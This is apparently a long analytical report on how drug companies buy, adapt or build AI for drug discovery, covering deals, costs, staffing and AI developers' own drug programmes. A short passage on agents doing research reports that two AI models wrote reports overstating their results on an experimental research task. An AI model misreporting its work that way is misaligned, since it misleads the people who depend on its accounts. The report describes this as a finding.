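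Chai's results help explain why repeated rounds matter. Its paper *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* reported that 16% of the antibodies designed by Chai-2, an earlier version of the software, bound their targets. Older methods often needed thousands to millions of designs to find one that did. Chai tried at most 20 designs on each of 52 targets and found a binder for about half of the targets, according to Wallstreetcn. If every design had a 16% chance of binding, 20 attempts would produce at least one binder about 97% of the time (1 − 0.84²⁰), so the successes must have clustered on easier targets. On harder targets, the first round often produces only failures, and the company needs to learn from them. Scientists can better decide what to change if they know whether a protein folded badly or folded well but missed its target.

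Drug companies are trying to develop drugs faster by automating laboratory work and screening more candidates by computer. GSK's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a platform that automates the design, synthesis and testing of oligonucleotides, short strands of genetic material that can switch genes off. Bristol Myers Squibb screens every small-molecule candidate with AI before it reaches a wet lab, chief executive Chris Boerner said at the Claude Science launch, according to MedCity News. The company wants to cut its development cycle times by 30%, and Boerner said it was well on the way to beating that target.

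At the same event, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board, said experiments in cells, animals and people take about 60% of the time needed to develop a drug. He thinks AI cannot shorten that part but could cut the whole process from about 12 years to seven or eight. Sixty per cent of 12 years is 7.2 years, so getting down to seven would require AI to eliminate practically all of the remaining time.

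### Building in-house at GSK

GSK seems to own more of its system than most of its competitors do. It employs data engineers and infrastructure specialists in a department called Onyx, which the job advertisement *GenAI Platform Engineer II* describes as GSK's research data ecosystem. GSK has also built a system of AI agents called JulesOS.

GSK's own evidence for the benefits varies in quality. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, its models combine genetics, cell biology and clinical studies. GSK says they helped confirm two proteins, IL-33 and TSLP, as promising targets, and that the approach could cut research time and cost by up to ten times. The savings are a forecast, and other companies were already developing drugs against both proteins. GSK's smaller claim about the antibiotic Blujepa is easier to believe. Computer simulations predicted how impurities would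 form in the drug during storage, so GSK could send regulators nine months of stability data instead of the standard 12.

GSK's in-house AI research relies partly on outside technology. Its oligonucleotide platform includes technology from its 2024 purchase of the company Elsie. It pays Relation for cell data, licenses models from Chai and the start-up Noetik, and uses a literature-search tool from Undermind, which says more than 1,000 GSK scientists use it daily. GSK controls the data and how the pieces fit together, and it can replace one piece without rebuilding the rest.

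### Lilly's joint laboratory with NVIDIA

Eli Lilly is building part of its system with NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. In January, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the two companies plan to spend up to $1 billion over five years on people, infrastructure and computing for a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Lilly's biologists and chemists will work beside NVIDIA's engineers. Their first project is to link Lilly's automated wet labs to its computers so that experiments can run around the clock and each result can improve the next prediction. Scientists will stay involved, in what the companies call a "scientist-in-the-loop" approach.

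The $1 billion is the most the two companies will spend together, an average of at most $200 million a year. Lilly gets engineers who would be hard to hire, and NVIDIA gets a demanding customer to develop its products with. Lilly also becomes more dependent on NVIDIA, because the laboratory will use NVIDIA's BioNeMo software and its next generation of chips. Moving the work to another supplier would probably be slow and expensive.

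Lilly already has its own supercomputer, which NVIDIA calls the most powerful in the industry. Its TuneLab platform gives small biotechnology companies access to models trained on Lilly's research data. In March 2026, Lilly licensed a group of early-stage drugs from Insilico Medicine. It also signed one of the first contracts for Chai's software. Aliza Apple, who runs TuneLab, said Lilly wants to adopt promising tools early and not rely only on what it has built.

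### Licensing a specialist's models

Traditionally, a drug company that wanted a specialist's help would hand over one to three targets and wait several years for molecules. Isomorphic Labs still works much like this. It keeps its models to itself and designs molecules, which partners such as Johnson & Johnson then test. Three deals in January 2026 gave drug companies the use of the models instead:

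- Lilly can use Chai's software on multiple targets. Chai Discovery is also training a separate model on Lilly's private data, which only Lilly may use. Lilly tested some of Chai's designs before signing.
- GSK has a five-year licence to Noetik's models of lung and colorectal cancer, which simulate how tumour cells and immune cells behave. The licence is non-exclusive, so Noetik can sell the same models to GSK's rivals.
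- Pfizer is working with Boltz, a company founded by three researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Boltz will build models for Pfizer's exclusive use that predict protein structures and how strongly small molecules bind.

The Noetik deal is the only one of the three with a published price. HEAL Security's *Pharma Bets Big on AI Platforms with Flurry of New Year Deals* (2026), a reprint of a trade-press article, reports $50 million upfront. According to Noetik's announcement, the $50 million includes near-term milestone payments, so GSK did not pay all of it on signing. GSK also pays an annual fee. In August 2026 Noetik reached the first milestone by delivering software that lets GSK run and fine-tune the models. Kim Branson, who leads AI at GSK, said a small amount of GSK's data was enough to produce accurate predictions, according to 1stOncology's *Noetik Achieves First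 Milestone in Landmark GSK Collaboration* (2026).

By October Chai had signed Pfizer, Novartis, argenx, Bristol Myers Squibb and GSK as well as Lilly, and investors had valued Chai at $3.8 billion. It has about 40 employees and no drugs of its own. Lilly's early access to Chai's software gave it a head start of about five months over Pfizer. Any longer-lasting advantage would have to come from the model trained on Lilly's data.

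### Company-wide contracts with AI developers

Other contracts cover the whole company. In April 2026 the Danish company Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic, announced that it would use OpenAI's technology in research, manufacturing and sales. OpenAI will also train Novo Nordisk's staff. The same month, the American company Merck agreed to a deal worth up to $1 billion with Google to use its Gemini models across the business. Google engineers will work with Merck's teams on site.

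Bristol Myers Squibb uses Anthropic's Claude and, for antibodies, Chai's specialist models. Sanofi's internal Digital Accelerator builds AI tools on Amazon's cloud, and Fortune reported in May 2026 that the company was also building its own AI ecosystem.

These contracts alone are weak evidence of how much research AI is doing, because companies can use the systems for many other things. More than 25,000 Novo Nordisk employees used an earlier system on Amazon's cloud to build over 2,500 chatbots, mostly for jobs such as drafting documents and finding information, according to IntuitionLabs' *Big Pharma & Hyperscaler AI Deals* (2026). Those jobs are not drug discovery, though the chatbots may save a lot of time.

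The most detailed public count of such deals is in a newsletter article, *ChatGPT, Claude, or Gemini?* (Big Pharma Sharma, 2026). It lists 27 partnerships between 21 drug companies and three AI developers as of May 2026. Anthropic had 14, OpenAI 11 and Google two. Six companies had deals with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other 15 had one deal each. About 82% of the deals involved research and discovery in some way. GSK was the only large company for which the writer found no such deal.

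The count covers only publicly named partnerships with those three developers, so it leaves out specialists such as Chai and Recursion, deals for NVIDIA's computers, academic collaborations and the companies' own data science teams. It may also miss companies that use a developer's model through a cloud provider. Each deal counts once whatever its size, so Merck's $1 billion agreement has the same weight as a pilot project. The 52% that went to Anthropic is therefore a share of announcements, not of spending or use. The GSK finding has a similar weakness, since a company can use an outside language model without announcing a partnership.

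### Guarding against dependence

A drug company that builds its research around one supplier's model risks the supplier raising its price, withdrawing the model or becoming a competitor. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google, already designs drugs. Suppliers can also restrict access to their strongest models.

One option for drug companies is to use more than one AI supplier. The six companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI can move work between them, although they would have to rewrite instructions and check that the replacement is as reliable. Having several suppliers doesn't always help. Merck uses Amazon mainly for computing infrastructure and Google for AI, so neither could immediately replace the other. A company that keeps a private set of solved problems from its own laboratories can quickly test whether a rival model is good enough to switch to.

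Contracts can protect a drug company's data. Novo Nordisk said its agreement with OpenAI included strict data protection, governance and human oversight, but that description leaves most of the terms unclear. The important questions are whether the supplier may train its general models on the customer's data, who owns the results, and what happens to a custom model when the contract ends. Lilly's exclusive right to use Chai's custom model keeps rivals from using it, but doesn't necessarily allow Lilly to keep using it without Chai.

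The strongest protection is a model that the company runs on its own machines. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms. Boltz's founders released their earlier models this way. But the company has to maintain the model itself and may have to accept a weaker one. A compromise is to rent a model with the right to fine-tune it, as GSK does with Noetik. GSK can adapt the model to its data but pays every year to keep using it.

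### Training on pooled data

Competing drug companies sometimes train a model together. Moran (2025), in *Pharma pools structural data to boost power of AI in drug discovery*, reported that several were training a shared model on their private structural data, which show the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often with a drug-like molecule attached.

Drug companies can train a model together without showing each other their data by using federated learning. A coordinator sends every company a copy of the same model. Each company trains its copy on its own computers and returns only the new parameters, the numbers that determine the model's predictions. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to companies with more data, and sends out the updated model for another round.

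Suppose three companies have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 structures, so their weights in the average are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If one parameter ends up as 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 in their three copies, the shared model gets 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44. The structures never leave the companies, but the parameters can still reveal something about the data, so coordinators often add encryption that lets them see only the average.

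Rivals agree to this because a model trained on one company's structures tends to do badly on proteins that the company has never studied. In the example, the smallest company contributes 1,000 structures and gets a model trained on 10,000. Its competitors get the same model, but they can't tell from its predictions of how molecules fit proteins which diseases the others are working on. Companies can still compete over targets, patents and trials. Ten companies, including GSK, AstraZeneca and Novartis, used federated learning to predict the effects of small molecules in MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022.

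The company with 6,000 structures gains the least compared with its rivals, so it has the most reason to stay out. This may be one reason Lilly took a different approach. It keeps Chai's custom model for itself and shares other models through TuneLab with small biotechnology companies, which are more likely to become its partners than its main competitors.

### Who depends on whom?

Some observers think drug companies have already lost much of their independence. In a commentary on the Lilly and Novo Nordisk deals, Unzyme Laboratories argues that both companies have accepted that they cannot build competitive AI themselves and must rent it on the suppliers' terms. Elliot Hershberg, a partner at the investment firm Amplify, said that the best biological models are getting harder for drug companies to build and maintain, and that only a few groups come close to the state of the art. The choice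 of general-purpose models is narrower still. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 25 of the 27 partnerships in Big Pharma Sharma's count.

Suppliers also want to do more of the work. Kauderer-Abrams told pharmaphorum that Claude is starting to help select targets and recommend whether to continue a drug programme, and forecast that within a few years a handful of people could run ten or twenty programmes with the help of AI agents. Kauderer-Abrams is selling the product, but if the forecast is right, drug companies would be paying suppliers for some of the judgement they now regard as their own.

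Some executives argue instead that the models are becoming commodities. Ramy Farid, chief executive of Schrödinger, told pharmaphorum that everybody has the same algorithms and that any company claiming its algorithm as a competitive advantage is lying. Garry Pairaudeau, who founded the AI company DaltonTx, argued more moderately that models and tools may become commodities, but that each company will adapt them to its own data and the results will depend on its expertise. Both run businesses that benefit if this is true, since Schrödinger produces simulated data for training AI and DaltonTx builds custom systems for drug companies.

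Farid's version is too strong. If all models were the same, GSK would not have needed a year to decide on Chai, and Austin would not have examined every company in the field before choosing it. Chai's success is also evidence against investor Marta Zanchi's remark in the same article that selling AI to drug companies as a technology "hasn't really worked very well".

Private data give drug companies some bargaining power, but less than the argument about commodities implies. GSK's deal with Relation suggests that even a large company's archives lack some of the data that new models need, and the data GSK pays for will help train Relation's model. Drug companies have a stronger position in clinical trials, where a supplier would need years and many expensive failures to build the same expertise. Narasimhan said that AI has largely not solved the problem of whether a target is the right one,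 so someone still has to pay for a trial to find out.

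## What does such a team cost in money and people?

A company can spend less than $10 million a year on AI research or more than $40 billion, depending on whether it pays for outside models, adapts models to its own data or trains a frontier model. Drug companies rarely publish what they spend on AI, so an estimate has to combine published prices with assumptions. Suppose a company starts ten drug projects a year, each AI employee costs $400,000 a year including benefits and overheads, and AI chips rent for $3 an hour.

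Ten projects a year are expensive even without AI. At the costs and success rates in Paul and colleagues' model, the company would spend about $116 million a year on the four stages before human trials and another $244 million on trials and regulatory review for the drugs that get that far. These costs would be higher at today's prices. For comparison, Eli Lilly spent about $11 billion on research and development in 2024, and UCB, a mid-sized company, spent about €1.8 billion, or $1.9 billion.

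### Paying for outside models

AI developers charge API customers by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. A comment on the forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* lists the price of Claude Opus 4.6 as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. According to the same comment, the AI agents in one of Anthropic's experiments on automating research cost about $22 an hour each. At that rate, twenty agents working around the clock would cost about $3.9 million a year.

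The agents also need chips to run specialist programs. The 2,500 chip-hours per target in Anthropic's protein-design study would cost $7,500, so ten rounds of design for each of ten targets would cost $750,000. A staff of ten adds $4 million, which brings the total to about $9 million. At this level, the largest data expense is employees' time spent putting old laboratory records into a usable form.

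The $9 million would pay for itself if it cut the cost of the stages before human trials by 8%. That should be easy to achieve if the models work at all, which helps explain why so many drug companies have signed contracts with AI developers. Some of those contracts, such as Merck's with Google, are far larger, but they cover much more than research.

### Adapting models to private data

A company that fine-tunes models, or trains specialist ones, needs many more chips. IntuitionLabs' *Pharma AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts Lilly's supercomputer, LillyPod, at 1,016 Nvidia chips and Roche's total at more than 3,500. At $3 per chip per hour, renting that many chips all year would cost about $27 million for Lilly and $92 million for Roche. Newer chips rent for more, but a company that keeps its own chips busy may pay less than it would in rent.

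GSK's deals give an idea of what models and data cost. The $50 million for Noetik's models, spread over five years, comes to $10 million a year before the annual fee. The maximum of $110 million for Relation's cell data comes to $22 million a year if those payments are also spread over five years.

Data are expensive because producing them requires experiments. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* (2026) covers a conference in May 2026 at which Eric Kauderer-Abrams of Anthropic said that biology, unlike mathematics and code, often has no single unambiguous answer to train a model on. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, chief executive of the specialist AI drug company Xaira Therapeutics, said his company addresses this by switching off single genes in cells, or treating the cells with chemicals, and measuring what changes. Xaira had done this in 16 kinds of cell setting before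 moving on to tissues more relevant to disease.

If 75 staff cost a combined $30 million and the use of outside models stays the same as before, the total is about $93 million a year. This is probably low for a very large company, since Lilly and NVIDIA plan to spend up to $200 million a year on their joint laboratory alone. But part of the money isn't an extra cost, because experiments that train a model can also advance a drug project.

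### Training a frontier model

A single training run for a frontier model costs less than outsiders had thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $210 million. This is not much more than a phase 3 trial, which cost $150 million in Paul and colleagues' older prices.

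According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the limit covers all of a model's training, including the later stage in which it learns by trial and error. According to a reply there, "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Claude Fable, to have used more. Smaller models cost much less to train. According to a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that training Claude Sonnet 3.7 had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

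A large drug company could therefore afford the chips for one run. LillyPod's advertised speed is over 9,000 petaflops, or 9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 320 days. Manufacturers usually quote speeds for low-precision arithmetic, so two or three years is more realistic. The model would be out of date by then.

The bigger expense is the research needed to make one training run succeed. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than on the final training of models it released. The $5 billion is nearly half of Lilly's research budget for that year and more than twice UCB's.

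Anthropic is now well past that level. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its staff cost another $1.7 billion that quarter. The table multiplies both quarterly figures by four to give yearly rates.

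| Yearly cost ($ million) | Paying for outside models | Adapting models | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models and licences | 4 | 14 | – |
| Computing | 1 | 27 | 40,000 |
| New data | – | 22 | not published |
| Staff | 4 | 30 | 6,800 |
| Total | 9 | 93 | 47,000 |
| Compared with Lilly's research spending in 2024 | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 4 times |
| Compared with UCB's | 0.5% | 5% | 24 times |

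The last column overstates what a drug company would need, because Anthropic uses much of its computing to serve customers. But it shows what a drug company would be competing with if it tried to stay at the frontier of AI.

### How Anthropic pays for it

Anthropic disclosed its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, and in later amendments. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year.

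Most of that loss came from an accounting change rather than spending. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that about $80 billion of losses in the first filing came from a rise in the value of Anthropic's own shares, which increased the recorded value of notes that convert into shares. Cash flow in the first half of the year was a positive $3.9 billion, and the company had about $131 billion on hand.

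Anthropic's commitments to buy computing are a larger risk. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion of them in the October filing. If that range leaves out the deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, and the $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that Anthropic will run itself, the total was about $800 billion, which is also Mowshowitz's figure. By the amendment of 10 November it was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due within a year. IntuitionLabs estimates that the entire drug industry spends about $200 billion to $250 billion a year on research.

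Some of the commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses their computers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). In May, it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until 2029, but either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

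Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company must order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It could lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, or be unable to pay if it orders too much. Amodei said the company plans around a cautious growth forecast that it expects to beat nine times out of ten.

A drug company that pays to use a model through an API avoids this gamble. Anthropic spreads the cost of each model over all its customers, so a company with a $4 million bill can use a model that it could not have built with its whole research budget. The company could still be affected if its supplier ordered too much capacity, because the supplier might then have to raise prices or cut back its research.

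### Which costs are falling?

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In its most striking example, getting 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions right cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. The average rate would give about 47-fold over 18 months, so the speed varies a lot between tests.

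The price of the best available model falls much more slowly. Claude Opus 3, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. Two years later, Opus 4.6 cost a third as much. A company saves the most by doing the same task with cheaper and cheaper models, but a drug company will often prefer the newest model, because a better choice of molecule is worth far more than the tokens cost.

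Training a model of a given ability is also getting cheaper. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms rather than more computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and the cost would fall from about $210 million to $35 million.

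But only a company that knows the methods gets this saving, and AI developers keep many of them secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said even disclosing how much computing the company used hurt it competitively, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. A drug company starting from published methods would therefore probably need much more computing for the same result.

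Developers keep spending more in total because they put the savings into more research, larger models and more customers. Josh You found that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The cost of experiments is not falling. A phase 3 trial needs the same number of patients whatever the price of tokens, and Deloitte's estimate of the cost per drug rose by 20% between 2024 and 2025. The example company with ten new projects a year would save $3.6 million from a 13-fold drop in model prices, or 1% of the projects' $360 million cost. Cheaper models will hardly change a drug company's budget directly, but they matter if they let scientists try more ideas or choose better ones.

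### Who does the work?

A drug company that rents models needs quite different people from one that adapts them. The next table shows one plausible way to staff the two teams budgeted above.

| Role | Work | Paying for outside models | Adapting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Choose, train and test models | 0 | 20 |
| Software engineers | Connect models to company systems and keep the computers running | 4 | 15 |
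| Data engineers | Put laboratory records into a consistent form | 2 | 15 |
| Computational chemists and biologists | Turn scientific questions into tasks for a model and judge the results | 3 | 15 |
| Laboratory automation engineers | Run the robots and return measurements to the models | 0 | 8 |
| Security and validation staff | Protect data and check that the system is reliable | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | 75 |

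The larger team could have fewer people. Chai Discovery manages with about 40 employees, although its customers do much of the laboratory testing. Neither the larger team nor the smaller one includes bench scientists, whose pay is part of the cost of each drug project.

The computational chemists and biologists may be the hardest to replace, because they know enough about both computing and their science to notice when a model's answer makes no chemical sense. A company can license a model within weeks, but judging by Cohen and Levinthal's argument, people with this background usually need years to learn the company's own projects.

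### What do AI researchers earn?

There is little evidence on AI pay in drug companies because they do not report it separately. US job advertisements for machine-learning scientists at large drug companies have generally offered base salaries of roughly $150,000 to $300,000. With bonuses, benefits and overheads, a reasonable guess at the full cost is $400,000 per person.

AI developers pay far more. Kabir calculates that Anthropic's average employee costs $106,920 a month, or almost $1.3 million a year. Stock made up about $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion in employee costs, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), which is based on Business Insider's reporting. Without the stock, the average is about $450,000 a year. These averages cover all 5,300 Anthropic employees, including those in sales and administration, so they are only a rough guide to researchers' pay.

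The best-known researchers earn much more than the average. Kabir mentions one who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year.

If the drug company had to match Anthropic's average pay for its 75-person team, the payroll would rise from $30 million to $96 million, and the total cost of adapting models from $93 million to $159 million. Lilly could afford that, but the total would be 8% of UCB's research budget. An established drug company also cannot easily offer shares that might multiply in value. But it does not have to match Anthropic's pay in full, because some machine-learning researchers, like the biologists in Stern's study, would probably accept less for work they prefer, such as medicines rather than chatbots.

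### Where do AI workers go?

The most detailed study of the competition for AI staff is *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, collected mainly from online professional profiles, and counts a job as AI-related if its title or description contains at least one of 213 terms. It traces workers who left an AI job at one listed company for a job at another in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia between 2010 and 2022.

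AI hiring became more concentrated. Among companies that hired any AI workers, the top tenth hired 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The figure for other kinds of work stayed near 83%, so AI hiring moved closer to that level but remained less concentrated.

Past hiring also helped companies attract AI workers more than it helped them attract other workers. In Li and colleagues' model, an American company that had hired twice as many AI workers as a competitor would attract about 2.07 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other workers. This small difference can compound over the years. In Southeast Asia, the ratio for AI workers was 2.36.

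The leading employers changed more often in AI than in other work, however. Li and colleagues scored each company by how many workers it attracted, giving more weight to workers from companies that were themselves well connected, and called the top tenth the core. On average, 72.6% of American companies in the AI core were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% of those in the core for other work. In Europe the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%. Companies outside the core also entered it about three times as often in AI as in other work, so a company that was late to AI hiring could still become a leading employer.

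Investors seem to value a strong position. A company whose score rose by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after allowing for its assets and the size of its AI and other workforces. Having more AI employees was associated with a slightly lower value when the other factors were held constant. This suggests that where a company's recruits come from may matter more than how many AI employees it has.

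Li and colleagues also studied 136 companies whose position had improved sharply. In the following years, these companies were worth about 10% more than similar ones, with a plausible range of about 1% to 21%. Their revenue also rose, but earnings did not clearly improve and costs did not fall relative to revenue. The hiring may not have caused the rise in value, because a company with good prospects attracts both researchers and investors.

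In 2022, no healthcare company was among the ten best-connected companies in either the United States or Europe. The American list had seven technology companies, led by Amazon and Alphabet, plus JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. AI workers who left American healthcare companies were also more likely than other people who left to go to technology companies.

The data end in 2022, before most companies had begun using generative AI and before the highest pay offers. They also leave out unlisted companies, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic, and they leave out people hired straight from university. Both omissions matter for drug research, because many specialist AI drug companies are unlisted and many of their researchers come from universities. The study is good evidence that AI hiring was becoming more concentrated, but it cannot show who is winning the competition now.

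### Can AI agents replace researchers?

An employee at $400,000 a year costs about $200 per hour worked, about nine times as much as an AI agent at $22 an hour. If agents could do the same work, even a small drug company could afford a large research team.

Anthropic has probably gone further than most companies in trying this. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) reports that the value of Claude's use inside the company, at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it passed the monthly cost of staff, excluding stock. Anthropic does not pay itself list prices, so its real cost was lower. Its workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so it has so far used agents to do more work rather than to employ fewer people. Revenue has still grown much faster than staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees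 as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that revenue per employee was previously $1.4 million.

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller amount. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI agents make engineering at AI developers 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and some progress comes from training with more computing power and data. These figures are one person's estimate, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to drug companies, whose experiments take months or years.

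Agents have also done poorly at open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though their test was easier because they already knew of the method.

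In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar weakness. They gave agents two research questions that other scientists had answered, but whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Although two questions are a very small sample, the agents managed the part of the work that is easiest to check and failed at the part that depends on judgement.

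Poor judgement by agents is expensive because an expert has to find their mistakes. Suppose an agent works for 20 hours at $22 an hour, and an expert then spends five hours at $200 an hour checking the result. Each attempt costs $1,440. If one attempt in five is sound, each sound result costs $7,200 and takes 25 hours of the expert's time. An expert who could do the job alone in 40 hours would cost $8,000, so the agents save only $800 and 15 hours of the expert's time. If only one attempt in ten is sound, using the agents costs almost twice as much as having the expert do the job alone. In this example, the cost of a sound result depends much more on how often the agents are right and how quickly someone can tell than on the price of the agents.

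This favours tasks with a quick and reliable check, such as writing software or designing proteins that a laboratory can test in bulk, over choosing a drug target, where the check is a clinical trial. As agents improve, a drug company might therefore need fewer software engineers but more people who can judge the agents' proposals.

These results may not hold for long. In November, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the rest of its title, those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The best evidence is also often confidential. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic let METR see internal information but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other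 developers. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

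## Why are AI developers starting drug programmes of their own?

Selling models to drug companies is a good business. Nine of the ten largest drug companies were paying Anthropic customers in September 2026. Yet Anthropic has bought two small biotechnology companies and now runs its own drug programmes. OpenAI has bought a company whose software coordinates drug programmes, and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, raised more than $7 billion within six months. An AI developer that owns drugs has to wait years for trial results, most of which will be disappointing, and it risks alienating its drug-company customers.

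### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic grew out of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. Alphabet founded Isomorphic a year later to turn this work into medicines, and Demis Hassabis runs both companies.

In 2024 DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how a drug-like molecule attaches to a protein, but they did not let other companies use it commercially. They lost this advantage within months, when Chai Discovery and the researchers who later founded Boltz released similar models that drug companies could use.

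Isomorphic Labs signed its first large partners in January 2024. Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront and Novartis paid $37.5 million, together less than 3% of the deals' maximum value. The rest, up to $2.9 billion, depended on the research meeting agreed milestones.

Investors have taken on more of the risk. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion and then, within six months, another $5 billion (Taylor, 2026). The investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia led the $5 billion round in November, and Alphabet also invested more, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026). The combined $7.1 billion would pay for about eight approved drugs at the costs in Paul and colleagues' model, but fewer than three at Deloitte's more recent estimate.

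Five years after its founding, Isomorphic had no drug in human trials and had postponed its first trial to the end of 2026. It reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases but gave no figures. The new investors are therefore betting on its software and staff, without evidence from patients.

Two days after announcing the $5 billion round, Isomorphic signed a deal with Merck to look for small-molecule drugs against one cancer target. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) gives the terms. Merck supplies data for Isomorphic's software, Isomorphic supplies molecular designs, and Merck then handles the animal studies, human trials, manufacturing and sales. Isomorphic receives an upfront payment of undisclosed size, further payments at milestones, and royalties, meaning a percentage of sales. It can also pay part of the development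 costs in return for higher royalties. If it can wait for early results before deciding, it can invest only in a drug that looks promising.

Alphabet now earns money from Merck in two ways. Google collects fees for its Gemini models whether or not Merck's drugs succeed, while Isomorphic collects royalties only if a drug reaches the market.

### Anthropic

Anthropic began by selling tools. When it launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, Kauderer-Abrams said he wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life sciences work to run on Claude (Çelebi, 2025, *Anthropic launches Claude for Life Sciences to speed up drug discovery*).

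In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a New York start-up with fewer than ten employees, for about $400 million in shares. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* (2026) reports that two of Coefficient's founders, Nathan Frey and Samuel Stanton, had worked on machine learning at Genentech, Roche's biotechnology subsidiary. Coefficient had revealed almost nothing about its technology, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the price was for software and how much for people. Anthropic could afford the price, which was about what it spent on computing every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

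Anthropic announced in June that it would run early drug programmes in diseases that established companies consider unprofitable. In September Kauderer-Abrams confirmed that it had a wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. A spokesperson said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic does some experiments there and pays outside labs for others, as most biotechnology companies do. It wants Claude to direct lab robots with limited human help, and in August it released a standard that helps AI operate equipment.

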